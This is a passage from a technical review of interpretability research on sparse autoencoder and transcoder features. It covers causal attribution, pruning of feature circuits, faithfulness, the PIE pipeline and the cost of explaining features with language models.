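"Causal" can also refer to what makes a feature active, as it does in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025). The paper studies CLIP, an image model that cuts a picture into patches much as a language model cuts text into tokens. CLIP's attention layers move information between patches, so a feature can be most active far from the evidence that activated it. People usually label an image feature by looking at the patches where it is most active, and so can miss that evidence.

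In one image, a feature the researchers call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor. Their method, CaFE, traces the activation backwards through the model and scores each patch of the image by how much it contributed. The highest-scoring patches showed spilled pills elsewhere in the image. Further inspection suggested that the feature fired only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face.

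To test the scores, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and added patches in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when they used CaFE's order than when they ordered patches by activation. They also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Before layer 9, the most active patches rarely differed from the patches CaFE scored as most important, but at layer 22 they differed for about 14 per cent of the features. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this count depends on subjective judgement.

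Something similar could easily happen in text, where a feature that is active on a full stop might be responding to the whole sentence before it. Tracing the feature's inputs would better explain what activates it, but wouldn't measure its effect on the output, which pruning requires.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Some of what a feature does is visible without any prompts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work from the weights of the SAE and the language model alone. For each word w in the vocabulary, they compute two scores:

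input score = e_i · E_w

output score = norm(d_i) · U_w

Here e_i is the direction the encoder uses to detect the feature, and E_w is the vector that represents w as an input to the model. Words with high input scores should activate the feature. The output score compares the feature's direction d_i, after the model's final rescaling (norm), with U_w, the vector the model uses to score w as a possible next word. This score is close to the first output-side method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

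Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten words are spelled alike and have similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few words. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B qualify by their output scores. The exact share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set partly by inspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early features have coherent input words and hardly any have coherent output words, while the late layers show the reverse.

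They then checked the predictions by setting features to zero, using 100 semantic features at each tested layer of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the prompt that activated each feature most, removing the feature changed the logit of the feature's top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For other features that were active at the same position and had directions of the same length, the median was 0.02 to 0.13.

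Many features that don't promote coherent words affect attention instead, which a list of promoted words wouldn't show. Liu and Deng also multiply each feature's direction by the weights of the next attention layer, to see whether it affects what a token attends to or how much attention the token receives. Measured by medians, removing features flagged for a very focused effect on what a token attends to changed the relevant attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing matched features did.

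A feature's weights show what effect it could have on the output, but its actual effect on a given prompt also depends on its activation there and on the later layers. A feature that strongly promotes "freezer" has no effect on a prompt where it is inactive. Liu and Deng tested each feature on the prompt most favourable to it and measured the effect on the word its weights suggested it would affect, so their results don't show how much the feature would matter to an answer chosen without reference to it. For pruning, weights are more useful for suggesting what to test than for ranking features.

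### One feature on many prompts

An effect measured on one prompt may not hold on others. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature on up to 64 prompts where it was active and recorded the change in every word's logit. They then compared the directions of these changes, which are the same if the feature always promotes the same words in the same proportions.

Features with one consistent direction were very rare. The features came from three SAEs of different designs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and were selected because they help determine which country the model assigns to a city. Even among features with at least eight usable prompts, only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 had one consistent direction. More features varied within a small set of directions, but many showed no pattern that the tests could identify.

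Features that serve an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, were even less consistent. Across four tasks and three SAEs, Hoang and colleagues selected 239 cases where a feature was active on nearly every example of a task, and only 3 had a consistent direction. This makes sense because copying "apple" and copying "car" requires promoting different words. These features still mattered. In a task where the prompt assigns labels to words, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

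A feature's overall score depends on how researchers combine its effects across prompts. If a feature raises the measure by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero, but its average absolute effect is 1. Marks and colleagues average signed effects over sentences built on one template, where a feature can be expected to play the same role each time. Sarkar and Deka average absolute values over varied text, which keeps features whose effects change direction.

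### Features tied to one word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features for which the right output to measure seems obvious, because each is tied to a single word. For the intervention tests, they chose features whose direction was much closer to one word's vector than to any other's. They set each feature to zero wherever it was active in 4,096 stretches of web text, and averaged

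Δ = logit of the word after removal − logit before

For comparison, they removed random features with similar activation strengths from the same SAE. They tested 208 layers, counting each layer separately for seven combinations of model and SAE type. In 178 of them, removing the single-word features lowered the word's logit reliably more than removing the random ones did.

Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison with control features that were similarly aligned with the word's vector, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests. These controls address the possible objection that a feature selected for pointing towards a word's vector will almost inevitably affect that word's logit.

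The typical effect was small, though. Of nearly 14,000 features for ordinary nouns, only 13 per cent changed their word's logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58 per cent for numbers and digits. A reliable difference between two groups of features does not show that the model needs each feature, which is what "causally necessary" suggests.

Where a feature's effect shows up depends on its layer. Removing Gemma Scope SAE features from Gemma 2 2B lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Removing early features disturbed the intermediate layers far more than removing late ones did. A filter that uses only a word's final logit will therefore tend to favour late features, even when early ones supply the information that later features use.

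Cho and colleagues also tested for redundancy by removing a feature and checking whether its word kept roughly the same rank in predictions read from the same layer. The word kept its rank for 62 to 71 per cent of Gemma Scope features in the two Gemma 2 models, and for 96 to 98 per cent of features in another family, LlamaScope. This is consistent with other features in LlamaScope carrying much of the same information. If two features can each produce the same effect, removing either one alone changes little, so a filter that tests features one at a time may drop both.

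They attribute this difference to how developers train each family of SAE. The LlamaScope tests used Llama 3.1 8B and a related DeepSeek model rather than Gemma, so part of the difference may come from the language models. Two types of SAE on the same Gemma models also differed in their effects, which at least supports the advice to repeat an ablation after changing the SAE.

### How many features have an effect

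Sarkar and Deka ask how the number of features with a noticeable effect grows as the dictionary gets larger. They start from a property of the language model itself, which they call the causal dimensionality of a layer. They compute how sensitive each output logit is to each entry of the activation vector, average over many texts, and find the independent directions in which the output is most sensitive. If λ_i is the share of the total sensitivity that belongs to direction i, then

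κ = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

Two directions give κ = 2 if they are equally important, and about 1.4 if their shares of the importance are 0.9 and 0.1. κ can't exceed the number of dimensions in the activation vector, which is 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B.

Calculating this directly takes too much compute, so they use SAEs as a stand-in. They ran seven layer 12 dictionaries, ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, on 200 texts of up to 512 tokens each. A feature counts as firing if it is active on more than one token in 10,000. It counts as causally active if its average absolute attribution score is above a fixed cut-off.

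As the dictionary grew 64-fold, the number of firing features grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number of causally active ones grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The share of firing features that passed the cut-off for causal activity therefore fell from 2.1 to 0.6 per cent. If this holds more widely, then as dictionaries grow, explaining every firing feature becomes a less efficient way to find those that affect the output.

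The starting count of 328 follows from the cut-off, which Sarkar and Deka set so that the top 2 per cent of the 16,384 features in the smallest dictionary would pass. They get the same number for the larger Gemma 2 9B because they set a new cut-off there in the same way. The comparison does let them claim that the scores have a similar distribution in both models. The growth to 1,427 is a real result, because the cut-off stayed fixed as the dictionary grew.

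The size of that growth depends heavily on the cut-off. The causally active features grew 4.4-fold when the cut-off was ten times higher, but 21.4-fold, faster than the firing features, when it was ten times lower. Sarkar and Deka had predicted growth below tenfold for at least four of five cut-offs. They found it for three, and report the test as a failure. They argue that the lower cut-offs mostly let in noise, which is plausible. But an appendix gives growth of only 4.0- to 4.7-fold for cut-offs from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.3-fold growth in the main text at 0.3 times.

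The result also depends on the choice of dictionaries. The main result comes from SAEs with the same average number of active features per token at every size. In the standard Gemma Scope series, where that number varies, the causally active count rose from 328 to 28,801. Sarkar and Deka regard the standard series as confounded because having more features active at once can inflate the scores. That is a good reason to prefer the matched series, but people who use the standard dictionaries shouldn't expect the 4.35-fold figure to apply.

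The estimate of where the count would level off is weaker. In the matched series the count fell to 171 before rising, and Sarkar and Deka fitted a curve to the four sizes after the low point. The curve levels off at about 1,990 features, with a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 4,225 by one method and 545 to 5,130 by another. They put more trust in the ratio of 1,990 to the vector's length, which is 0.86, but dividing by a known constant doesn't remove uncertainty. After the division, the second interval is 0.24 to 2.2, and most of it lies above the theoretical maximum of 1.

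Their control experiments suggest that the number of features passing the cut-off is a poor indicator of whether an SAE has found meaningful directions. When they replaced the trained decoder with random directions, 225 features still passed. When they replaced the encoder instead, nearly every feature became active and 3,040 passed. In a toy model with 50 known causal directions, none of 24 trained SAEs recovered a single direction by the researchers' criteria.

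Relevant features scored highly when the prompts suited the task. In one layer of Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues had identified 56 features that help with verb agreement. On verb-agreement sentences, the top 1 per cent of features by attribution score included 24 of the 56, and the top 5 per cent included 55. Sarkar and Deka recovered only 4 per cent when they used general text.

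## Pruning first, then explaining what is left

Two years before Chen and colleagues argued for pruning first, Marks and colleagues were already doing so. They looked for the features that most affected a behaviour and interpreted only those.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues study verb agreement with pairs of sentence openings such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees", which the model must continue with "has" or "have". They estimate each feature's average effect with integrated gradients and keep the features that pass a threshold. They use a similar estimate to find which links between the remaining features matter.

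The circuit can also include the SAEs' reconstruction errors. Each error counts as one node, like a feature occurrence, even though it is a whole vector that nobody can interpret.

To test a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's average score on the output measure, m(C) is the score with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is the score with every node set to its average. If these are 4, 3 and 0, faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out features that work against the right answer.

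About 100 nodes were enough to explain most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for Gemma 2 2B. With neurons instead of features, explaining half of the performance took around 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The comparison favors the features, since some of the nodes counted with them are whole error vectors. Removing the errors from the model's main activation vectors severely damaged performance. The test also left out the first third of each circuit, because features there tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from those that produced the circuit.

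To get circuits small enough to read, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold, which left 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. In both models, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others mark where the relative clause begins and ends, which helps to carry that information past "that the teacher sees". Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track whether its main noun is singular or plural. This is a clear account of how the models choose a verb, but the circuits behind it each have a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they reproduce only about a fifth of the behaviour.

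They also automated the choice of behaviour by grouping similar predictions from a large body of text, and produced circuits for thousands of groups. One group consisted of sequences such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". In its circuit, Pythia combines general features for "the next item" with narrower ones that recognise a repeated pattern and copy the number from it. The circuits in the online collection are unlabelled, presumably because there are too many to read through, even though each is small.

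### Using a circuit to remove a bias

Marks and colleagues then used circuits to repair a classifier they had trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was male and every nurse was female, so the Pythia version mostly learned to recognise gender. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time and their profession 61.9 per cent of the time.

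Their method, SHIFT, finds the features that most affect the classifier. A person then reads each one and sets to zero those that are irrelevant to the task. The Pythia circuit had 67 features, of which they judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. Removing the 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5 per cent and reduced how often the predictions matched gender to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. They then retrained the final layer on the same biased data, which raised accuracy on profession to 93.1 per cent, compared with 93.0 per cent for a classifier trained on balanced data.

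With Gemma, removing 43 of 46 features raised accuracy from 67.7 to only 76.0 per cent, and retraining then raised it to 95.0. Another method, which classifies biographies by their similarity to chosen concepts, reached 90.2 on Gemma, so SHIFT scored higher only after retraining.

The causal filter finds the gender features because the classifier relies on them, but it doesn't show which features the classifier ought to rely on. Someone has to judge that using explanations of what each feature means.

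It is less clear how much skill the reading required. For Pythia, the person's selection matched the accuracy of an automatic one that used the balanced labels. But both selections removed 55 of the circuit's 67 features, so they had to have at least 43 in common. Removing 55 random features had almost no effect, but those features probably came from the whole dictionary, in which case most of them would have been inactive anyway.

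### Pruned attribution graphs

Where Marks and colleagues average effects over a set of sentences, Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph for a single prompt. They also count a feature's indirect influence through other features. They take the absolute size of every link and rescale the links into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled links and I is the identity matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

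B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose feature P supplies 0.6 of feature Q's input, and Q supplies 0.5 of the output's input. P also supplies 0.1 of the output's input directly. P's total influence on the output is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. The algorithm ranks the nodes by this total and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80 per cent of all influence. It then prunes the links in a similar way, with a threshold of 98 per cent. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* describes a public tool with the same two defaults.

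They show how different thresholds change the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness here is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from pruned nodes or errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
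| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The top 27 nodes add more completeness than the next 209, but there is no obvious cutoff. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand, to balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph readable.

The ranking reflects real effects. In a test on 20 prompts that removed each feature in turn, total influence predicted the KL divergence in the original model's output better than direct links or activation strength did. However, taking absolute values hides cancellation. A feature that supports an answer along one path and opposes it equally along another gets a high rank, even though removing it might change nothing.

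Ameisen and colleagues mostly labelled the surviving features by hand because they found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. They also grouped features that play the same role on a prompt, such as three features for "digital" in different cases and contexts. Newer work uses language models for these steps. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), GPT-5 mini describes each feature in a pruned graph using five texts that activate it and the words it promotes and suppresses. The node threshold is 0.7 in one experiment and only 0.4 in others. *ADAG* (2026) works with neurons instead of SAE features. It drops neurons whose attribution is below a threshold, groups the rest automatically, and has a language model describe each group.

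### How PIE scores features

Chen and colleagues turned this order of work into PIE (prune, interpret, evaluate), a pipeline with a fixed budget. It uses CLTs with 524,288 features for Llama 3.2 1B and 425,984 for Gemma 2 2B.

The pruning stage needs two prompts: the original, and a corrupted version that changes the information the answer depends on. For feature f at token position t, the score is

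S(f, t) = Σ_s (Δa_f(t) · W_f^(s))ᵀ ∇_{h_s(t)} L

Δa_f(t) is the feature's activation on the original prompt minus its activation on the corrupted one. W_f^(s) is the vector that one unit of the feature writes to site s, one of the later points in the model that the feature contributes to. The gradient ∇_{h_s(t)} L is how fast the output measure L changes with the activation vector h at that site. The sum runs over all these sites.

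For example, suppose a feature's activation is 2 units higher on the original prompt, and it writes (1, 0) to one layer and (0.5, 0.5) to the next. If the gradients there are (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.4, 0.2), its contributions are 0.6 and −0.2, for a total score of 0.4. This method, Feature Attribution Patching (FAP), is a version of attribution patching. It subtracts in the opposite order from the formula given earlier, so a positive score means the feature helps the model's original behaviour.

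For each prompt, FAP keeps the K occurrences with the largest absolute scores. PIE then pools the distinct features from all prompts, has GPT-5.2 explain each one from its 40 strongest examples, and scores the explanations with measures based on FADE.

### Features that matter together

FAP scores each occurrence separately, so it can discard a feature that does little alone but a lot in combination. Chen and colleagues' extension, FAP-Synergy, reconsiders the features near the cut-off. It treats the clearly important ones as a core and tests each borderline feature b with a core feature c:

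synergy(b, c) = R({b, c}) − R({b}) − R({c})

R is how much of the output measure the listed features recover. If b alone recovers 0.1, c alone recovers 0.3 and both together recover 0.6, their synergy is 0.2.

Testing every pair would take too long, so the method samples eight core partners for each borderline feature. It takes the median synergy and divides it by the median effect of the partners alone. The new score is

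S′ = z_base + λ · max(0, z_syn)

where z_base is the rescaled FAP score, z_syn is the rescaled synergy, and λ is 3. A borderline feature with a base score of 0.5 and a synergy of 0.1 gets 0.8, so it overtakes one with a base score of 0.7 and no synergy. Negative synergy, which suggests redundancy, doesn't lower the score. Using the median means that the method rewards features that work well with many others. A feature that depended entirely on one partner would have a median of zero and gain nothing.

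Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a feature in Llama's first layer that is active on "J", "Java" and "Jacob". It fell just below FAP's cut-off, but FAP-Synergy recovered it. Its synergy with a later feature for given names was 0.156. They suggest that the early feature detects a word starting with J, which increases the model's confidence that the word is a name.

That is plausible, but the same feature had a synergy of −0.375 with a feature specific to "Jacob", an interaction more than twice as strong. On a prompt about Jacob, the rescued feature may therefore mostly repeat what the Jacob feature already supplies. The synergy figures also measure only how much the features' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Showing that the J feature amplifies the name feature would require changing the J feature and measuring how the name feature responds.

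### Comparing five ways to prune

Chen and colleagues tested FAP and FAP-Synergy against three other methods. The first keeps the occurrences with the highest activation. The second, FActP, uses exact activation patching on one occurrence at a time. The third, CLT-RelP, replaces FAP's gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, which uses different rules to pass credit for an output back through the network.

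One of their two tasks is the Alice-and-Bob test described earlier, known as indirect object identification (IOI), which they ran on 2,000 templated prompts. The other is a programming task in which the model completes a function's documentation. They measured the KL divergence at the last token between the outputs of the original model and the CLT version restricted to the kept features. The average results on IOI were as follows (lower is better).

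| Method | Llama, K = 50 | Llama, K = 100 | Llama, K = 800 | Gemma, K = 50 | Gemma, K = 100 | Gemma, K = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 0.87 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| FActP | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| CLT-RelP | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| FAP | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

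Activation strength is a poor guide to which features matter. FAP does much better at every budget on this task, which supports filtering features by their estimated effect.

FAP-Synergy's advantage over FAP is mostly confined to K = 50. At K = 100, the best setting found by tuning on 500 separate prompts lowered KL by only about 0.001. Even at K = 50, patching features one at a time (FActP) does as well as FAP-Synergy on Gemma, with a KL of 0.81 compared with 0.82. The two also tie on Gemma's documentation task, at 0.40. FAP-Synergy keeps a small lead over FActP on Llama.

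FActP hardly improves as the budget grows. Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that other features compensate when one is changed, so most single changes have no measurable effect. On average, only about 255 occurrences per prompt had a non-zero effect on Llama and 185 on Gemma, and beyond those the ranking is random. The lack of measurable effects can't be the whole explanation, because FActP's KL on Llama falls only from 1.26 to 1.22 between K = 50 and K = 200, before it runs out of occurrences with non-zero effects. A ranking based on single changes seems to choose poor combinations even among features with measurable effects.

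On the documentation task, a budget of 50 occurrences achieves very little with Gemma. All five methods score between 0.40 and 0.43. Keeping the most active occurrences gives 0.43 at K = 50, 100 and 200, which suggests that 0.43 is close to the score for keeping nothing. FAP's score falls to 0.12 at K = 800, so the relevant features exist, but 50 occurrences don't capture much of their effect.

### The claimed saving of a third

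On IOI, FAP-Synergy with 50 occurrences roughly matches FAP with 75. Both score 1.22 on Llama, while on Gemma FAP-Synergy scores 0.82 and FAP scores 0.81. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that FAP-Synergy cuts the work of interpretation by 33 per cent.

However, the budget counts occurrences rather than the distinct features that need explaining. With K = 100, the 2,000 Llama prompts have up to 200,000 kept occurrences but only about 4,400 distinct features. Dropping an occurrence from one prompt saves nothing if the same feature is kept in another. The real saving could therefore be smaller than a third, or larger if the lowest-ranked occurrences tend to involve features that rarely appear elsewhere. The 33 per cent figure holds for a single prompt on which every kept feature occurs once.

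The reduction isn't specific to synergy either. FActP reaches the same KL on Gemma with 50 occurrences, but it needs more than 4,000 model runs per prompt to find them.

### How much 100 occurrences reproduce

Chen and colleagues write that the relevant computation "is concentrated in a tiny causal core". Their faithfulness results for FAP on IOI are less clear-cut. They calculate faithfulness with the same basic formula as Marks and colleagues, but use the corrupted prompt as the baseline instead of average activations, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

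| K | Share of Llama's active occurrences | Faithfulness, Llama | Faithfulness, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 4.8% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 9.6% | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 800 | 19.1% | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Keeping 100 feature occurrences recovers about a third of Llama's preference for the right name, and recovering three quarters takes about a fifth of the active set. (The paper's text gives FAP's score on Llama at K = 50 as 0.30, but that is the score for FAP-Synergy.) In the tuning run at K = 100, which had nearly the same KL as the main experiment on Llama, pruning changed the model's prediction on 44.6 per cent of prompts. The explanations of those 100 occurrences therefore often describe a circuit that gives a different answer from the model's.

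The KL on Llama falls from 1.13 to 0.22 as K rises from 100 to 800, so most of the mismatch at K = 100 comes from leaving features out, and the CLT's own errors probably explain little of it. Chen and colleagues concentrate on budgets of 200 or less because people struggle to understand circuits with 400 or more features, which is a good reason to want a small circuit but isn't evidence that the model uses one.

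Faithfulness also varies a lot between prompts. On Gemma at K = 100, it has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.43. With CLT-RelP at K = 800, the mean is 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, but the standard deviation is 0.77, so faithfulness must be far below 1 on many prompts and far above it on others.

### The comparison with random selection

The main argument for the tiny core is that FAP needs only 100 occurrences, while random selection needs about 4,000, or 40 times as many. But Llama has only 4,188 active occurrences on an average prompt, so random selection has to keep about 96 per cent of them.

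This is hard to reconcile with the other results. A random 4,000 of the 4,188 occurrences would include, on average, about 764 of FAP's top 800. Those 800 alone bring the KL down to 0.22, yet the random 4,000 apparently only match the 1.13 that FAP reaches with 100. Both results can hold only if losing a few important occurrences raises the KL enormously, or if the two tests differ in some other way.

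Random selection is also a weak baseline. A researcher without causal estimates could pick the most active features instead. On IOI with Llama, that approach overtakes the 100 occurrences chosen by FAP once it includes between 200 and 400. In the other three combinations of model and task, it needs roughly 800. By this comparison, causal ranking cuts the number of occurrences needed by a factor of between two and eight, which is still a useful reduction but far from 40-fold.

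All these figures come from two models with one or two billion parameters. The templated prompts probably also favour pruning, because sentences with the same structure can reuse the same features. A varied set of prompts would probably need more distinct features for the same K.

### What a small circuit leaves out

Chen and colleagues give an example of pruning too far. On a prompt that begins "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument", one Llama feature is active on the "and" that joins the two names, and it marks them as a pair. FAP and FAP-Synergy both keep this feature in the circuit at K = 100 but drop it from the smaller circuit at K = 50.

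The scoring method may be partly responsible. If the corrupted prompt also joins two names with "and", the feature's activation will barely change, and FAP will give it a low score even if the model depends on it. Synergy might have kept the feature, but only if the feature worked well with most of the sampled partners. Faithfulness wouldn't necessarily reveal the loss either, because a circuit can favour the right name without representing how the sentence is built.

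*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives a more extreme example, using a method that splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. A graph of just six components reproduces the prediction "her" in "The princess lost her crown". The same components at the same positions also work on "The lady lost her crown". But the graph fails under adversarial tests, which search for conditions that break it. When the researchers pruned under those tests instead, about 150 components survived, all of which probably play some part in the prediction.

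## What each approach costs

The practical case for pruning is that it saves money, and how much it saves depends on a simple sum:

total cost = N × (e + s) + A + C

N is the number of distinct features to explain, e is the price of explaining one, and s is the price of scoring its explanation. A is the computation used to record where features are active, and C is the computation used to estimate causal effects. Pruning lowers N and adds C, but it hardly changes A because one pass over a body of text records the activity of every feature.

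### The price of one feature

*Semantic Regexes* (2025), a comparison of formats for explanations, breaks down the price of explaining one feature:

e = P_in × (T_prompt + T_feature) + P_out × T_out

P_in and P_out are the prices of an input and an output token. T_prompt is the length of the fixed instructions, T_feature the length of the example texts, and T_out the length of the explanation. For an ordinary plain-English explanation, the three lengths are 483, 524 and 30 tokens. At GPT-4o mini's 2025 prices of $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens, each feature costs $0.00017 to explain. GPT-4o costs 17 times as much, at $0.0028, and improves the results little. On 520 GPT-2 features, using GPT-4o for both explaining and scoring left the average detection score at 0.86 and raised clarity from 0.71 to 0.73.

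Other published figures are much higher. In July 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 ($0.0009 per feature) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($0.0057), compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods ($0.13). Much of that higher cost came from simulation, which used about 24,000 input tokens to test an explanation on five texts, compared with about 780 for detection or fuzzing.

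The $8,500 seems to include very little scoring. EleutherAI's rates for Claude were $3,400 per million features to explain them and $2,540 per million to score them on five texts each, which comes to about $8,900 for 1.5 million features. Running one test on 70 texts per feature, as EleutherAI did in its experiments, would raise the total to about $58,000.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) paid about $50 to explain and score 540 features, or $0.093 each, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. Explaining cost only $5, and scoring cost the other $45 because GPT-4.1 judged each explanation on 100 texts for detection and 100 for fuzzing. They had picked these features from two million by how often each was active in different languages. At the same price per feature, interpreting all two million would have cost about $194,000.

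Chen and colleagues estimate that PIE costs $0.0235 per feature at OpenAI's January 2026 list prices. Explaining a feature costs about $0.0098, with GPT-5.2 reading about 4,000 tokens at $1.75 per million and writing 200 at $14 per million. Scoring the explanation costs about $0.0137, with GPT-5 mini reading 22,650 tokens at $0.25 per million and writing 4,000 at $2 per million.

| Models | Prices from | Cost per feature | Texts used to score each explanation |
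|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | $0.0009 | apparently 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2024 | $0.0057 | apparently 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | $0.093 | 200 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2025 | $0.00017 | none |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | $0.0028 | none |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | January 2026 | $0.0235 | 250, plus synthetic ones |

The highest figure is more than 500 times the lowest, mostly because the amount of scoring and the choice of model differ. A cost per feature therefore means little unless the source also gives both.

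Prices for cheap models have fallen since January. *Explanation-Guided Evolution of LLM-driven Feature Engineering* (2026), a paper on a different use of language models, lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, PIE's tokens would cost $0.0048 per feature, a fifth of the original figure, or $0.0005 without scoring. This assumes Haiku would use about as many tokens and explain features about as well.

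Scoring can be cheaper still. In the paper on fuzzing's hidden cues, Chen tried Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers instead of writing text. Running detection with it on 425,984 features, the size of PIE's Gemma dictionary, would cost a projected $32. PIE's scoring measures more than detection does, but it would cost about $5,800 for the same number of features. On 50 features, Jev's detection accuracy was 0.80 with the right explanations and 0.50 with shuffled ones, so its scores depend on what the explanations say.

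### What PIE's savings compare

Chen and colleagues multiply their price per feature by four different counts. For Llama, the results are as follows.

| What gets explained | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything active on one prompt | 4,188 occurrences | $98.42 |
| What pruning keeps on one prompt (K = 100) | 100 occurrences | $2.35 |
| The whole dictionary | 524,288 features | $12,320.77 |
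| What pruning keeps on 2,000 prompts of one task | about 4,400 features | $103.40 |

The $98 figure counts each occurrence of a feature as a separate feature, so it includes the cost of a feature ten times if that feature is active on ten tokens. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the $2.35 figure is a maximum for the same reason.

The 42-fold saving on a single prompt comes from choosing K = 100, since 4,188 divided by 100 is about 42. With K = 800, explaining the circuit would cost up to $18.80 and the saving would be about fivefold, but the circuit recovers about three quarters of Llama's preference for the right name, compared with a third at K = 100.

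The difference between $12,321 and $103 combines two savings. The first comes from ignoring features that are never active on the task, which requires no causal estimate. The second comes from pruning the active features. Comparing the 4,400 kept features with all the distinct features active anywhere in the 2,000 prompts would isolate this second saving.

That total must be at least 4,400, already more than the 4,188 occurrences on an average prompt. It may not be many times higher, because similar prompts tend to activate the same features. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives counts for 1,600 prompts that differ in the summary the model judges. At the last token, one layer of Gemma 3 had 43 to 46 active features per prompt, but only 132 to 152 across all 1,600 prompts. For Qwen 3.5, the combined count was about twice the count for one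 prompt.

If PIE's prompts followed the same pattern, they would have roughly 8,400 to 12,600 active features in total, which would cost $197 to $295 to interpret. Pruning would then save between a half and two thirds of that cost, compared with more than 99 per cent in the published comparison. This is a rough guess. The true total could be larger, because overlap is probably unusually high at the last token of a fixed prompt, or smaller, because the estimate counts occurrences as features. Still, for prompts built on one template, most of the published saving may come from leaving out inactive features.

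### When explaining the whole dictionary pays for itself

A researcher who studies many tasks might do better to explain the whole dictionary once. At PIE's prices, this costs the same as 119 pruned tasks of 2,000 prompts each, or about 5,200 single prompts with 100 features each, if no two tasks or prompts share a feature.

Tasks on the same model will share some features, and nobody needs to pay for the same explanation twice. Suppose a share q of each later task's features already has explanations. The break-even number of tasks is then

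T = 1 + (rD/n − 1) / (1 − q)

D is the size of the dictionary, n is the number of features each task keeps, and r is the price per feature for the whole dictionary divided by the price per feature for the pruned tasks. Overlap between tasks favours pruning because each new task adds fewer features to interpret. If half of each new task's features were already interpreted for earlier tasks (q = 0.5) and r is 1, the break-even point rises from 119 tasks to 237.

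Skipping the scores has the opposite effect only if the researcher skips them for the whole dictionary and keeps them for the pruned tasks. This can make sense because someone reading a circuit relies on every explanation in it, while someone with a fully explained dictionary can wait and score only the features that turn out to matter. If neither approach includes scoring, the break-even point returns to 119.

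| Prices | No overlap | Half the features shared | Four fifths shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE's prices, both scored | 119 tasks | 237 | 592 |
| PIE's prices, dictionary unscored | 50 | 98 | 244 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, dictionary unscored | 13 | 24 | 59 |

With Haiku, explaining every feature in the Llama dictionary would cost about $260 without scoring the explanations. Explaining and scoring only the features kept after pruning for one task would cost about $21. The cost hardly matters for a model this small, so a group might reasonably explain every feature to avoid choosing which to interpret in advance.

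The number of features per task matters even more than the price. On PIE's templated prompts, each kept feature recurs about 45 times. If the prompts were so varied that no feature recurred, one task would need 200,000 explanations, which would cost $4,700, and explaining the whole dictionary would pay for itself by the third task. Real prompt sets fall between these extremes.

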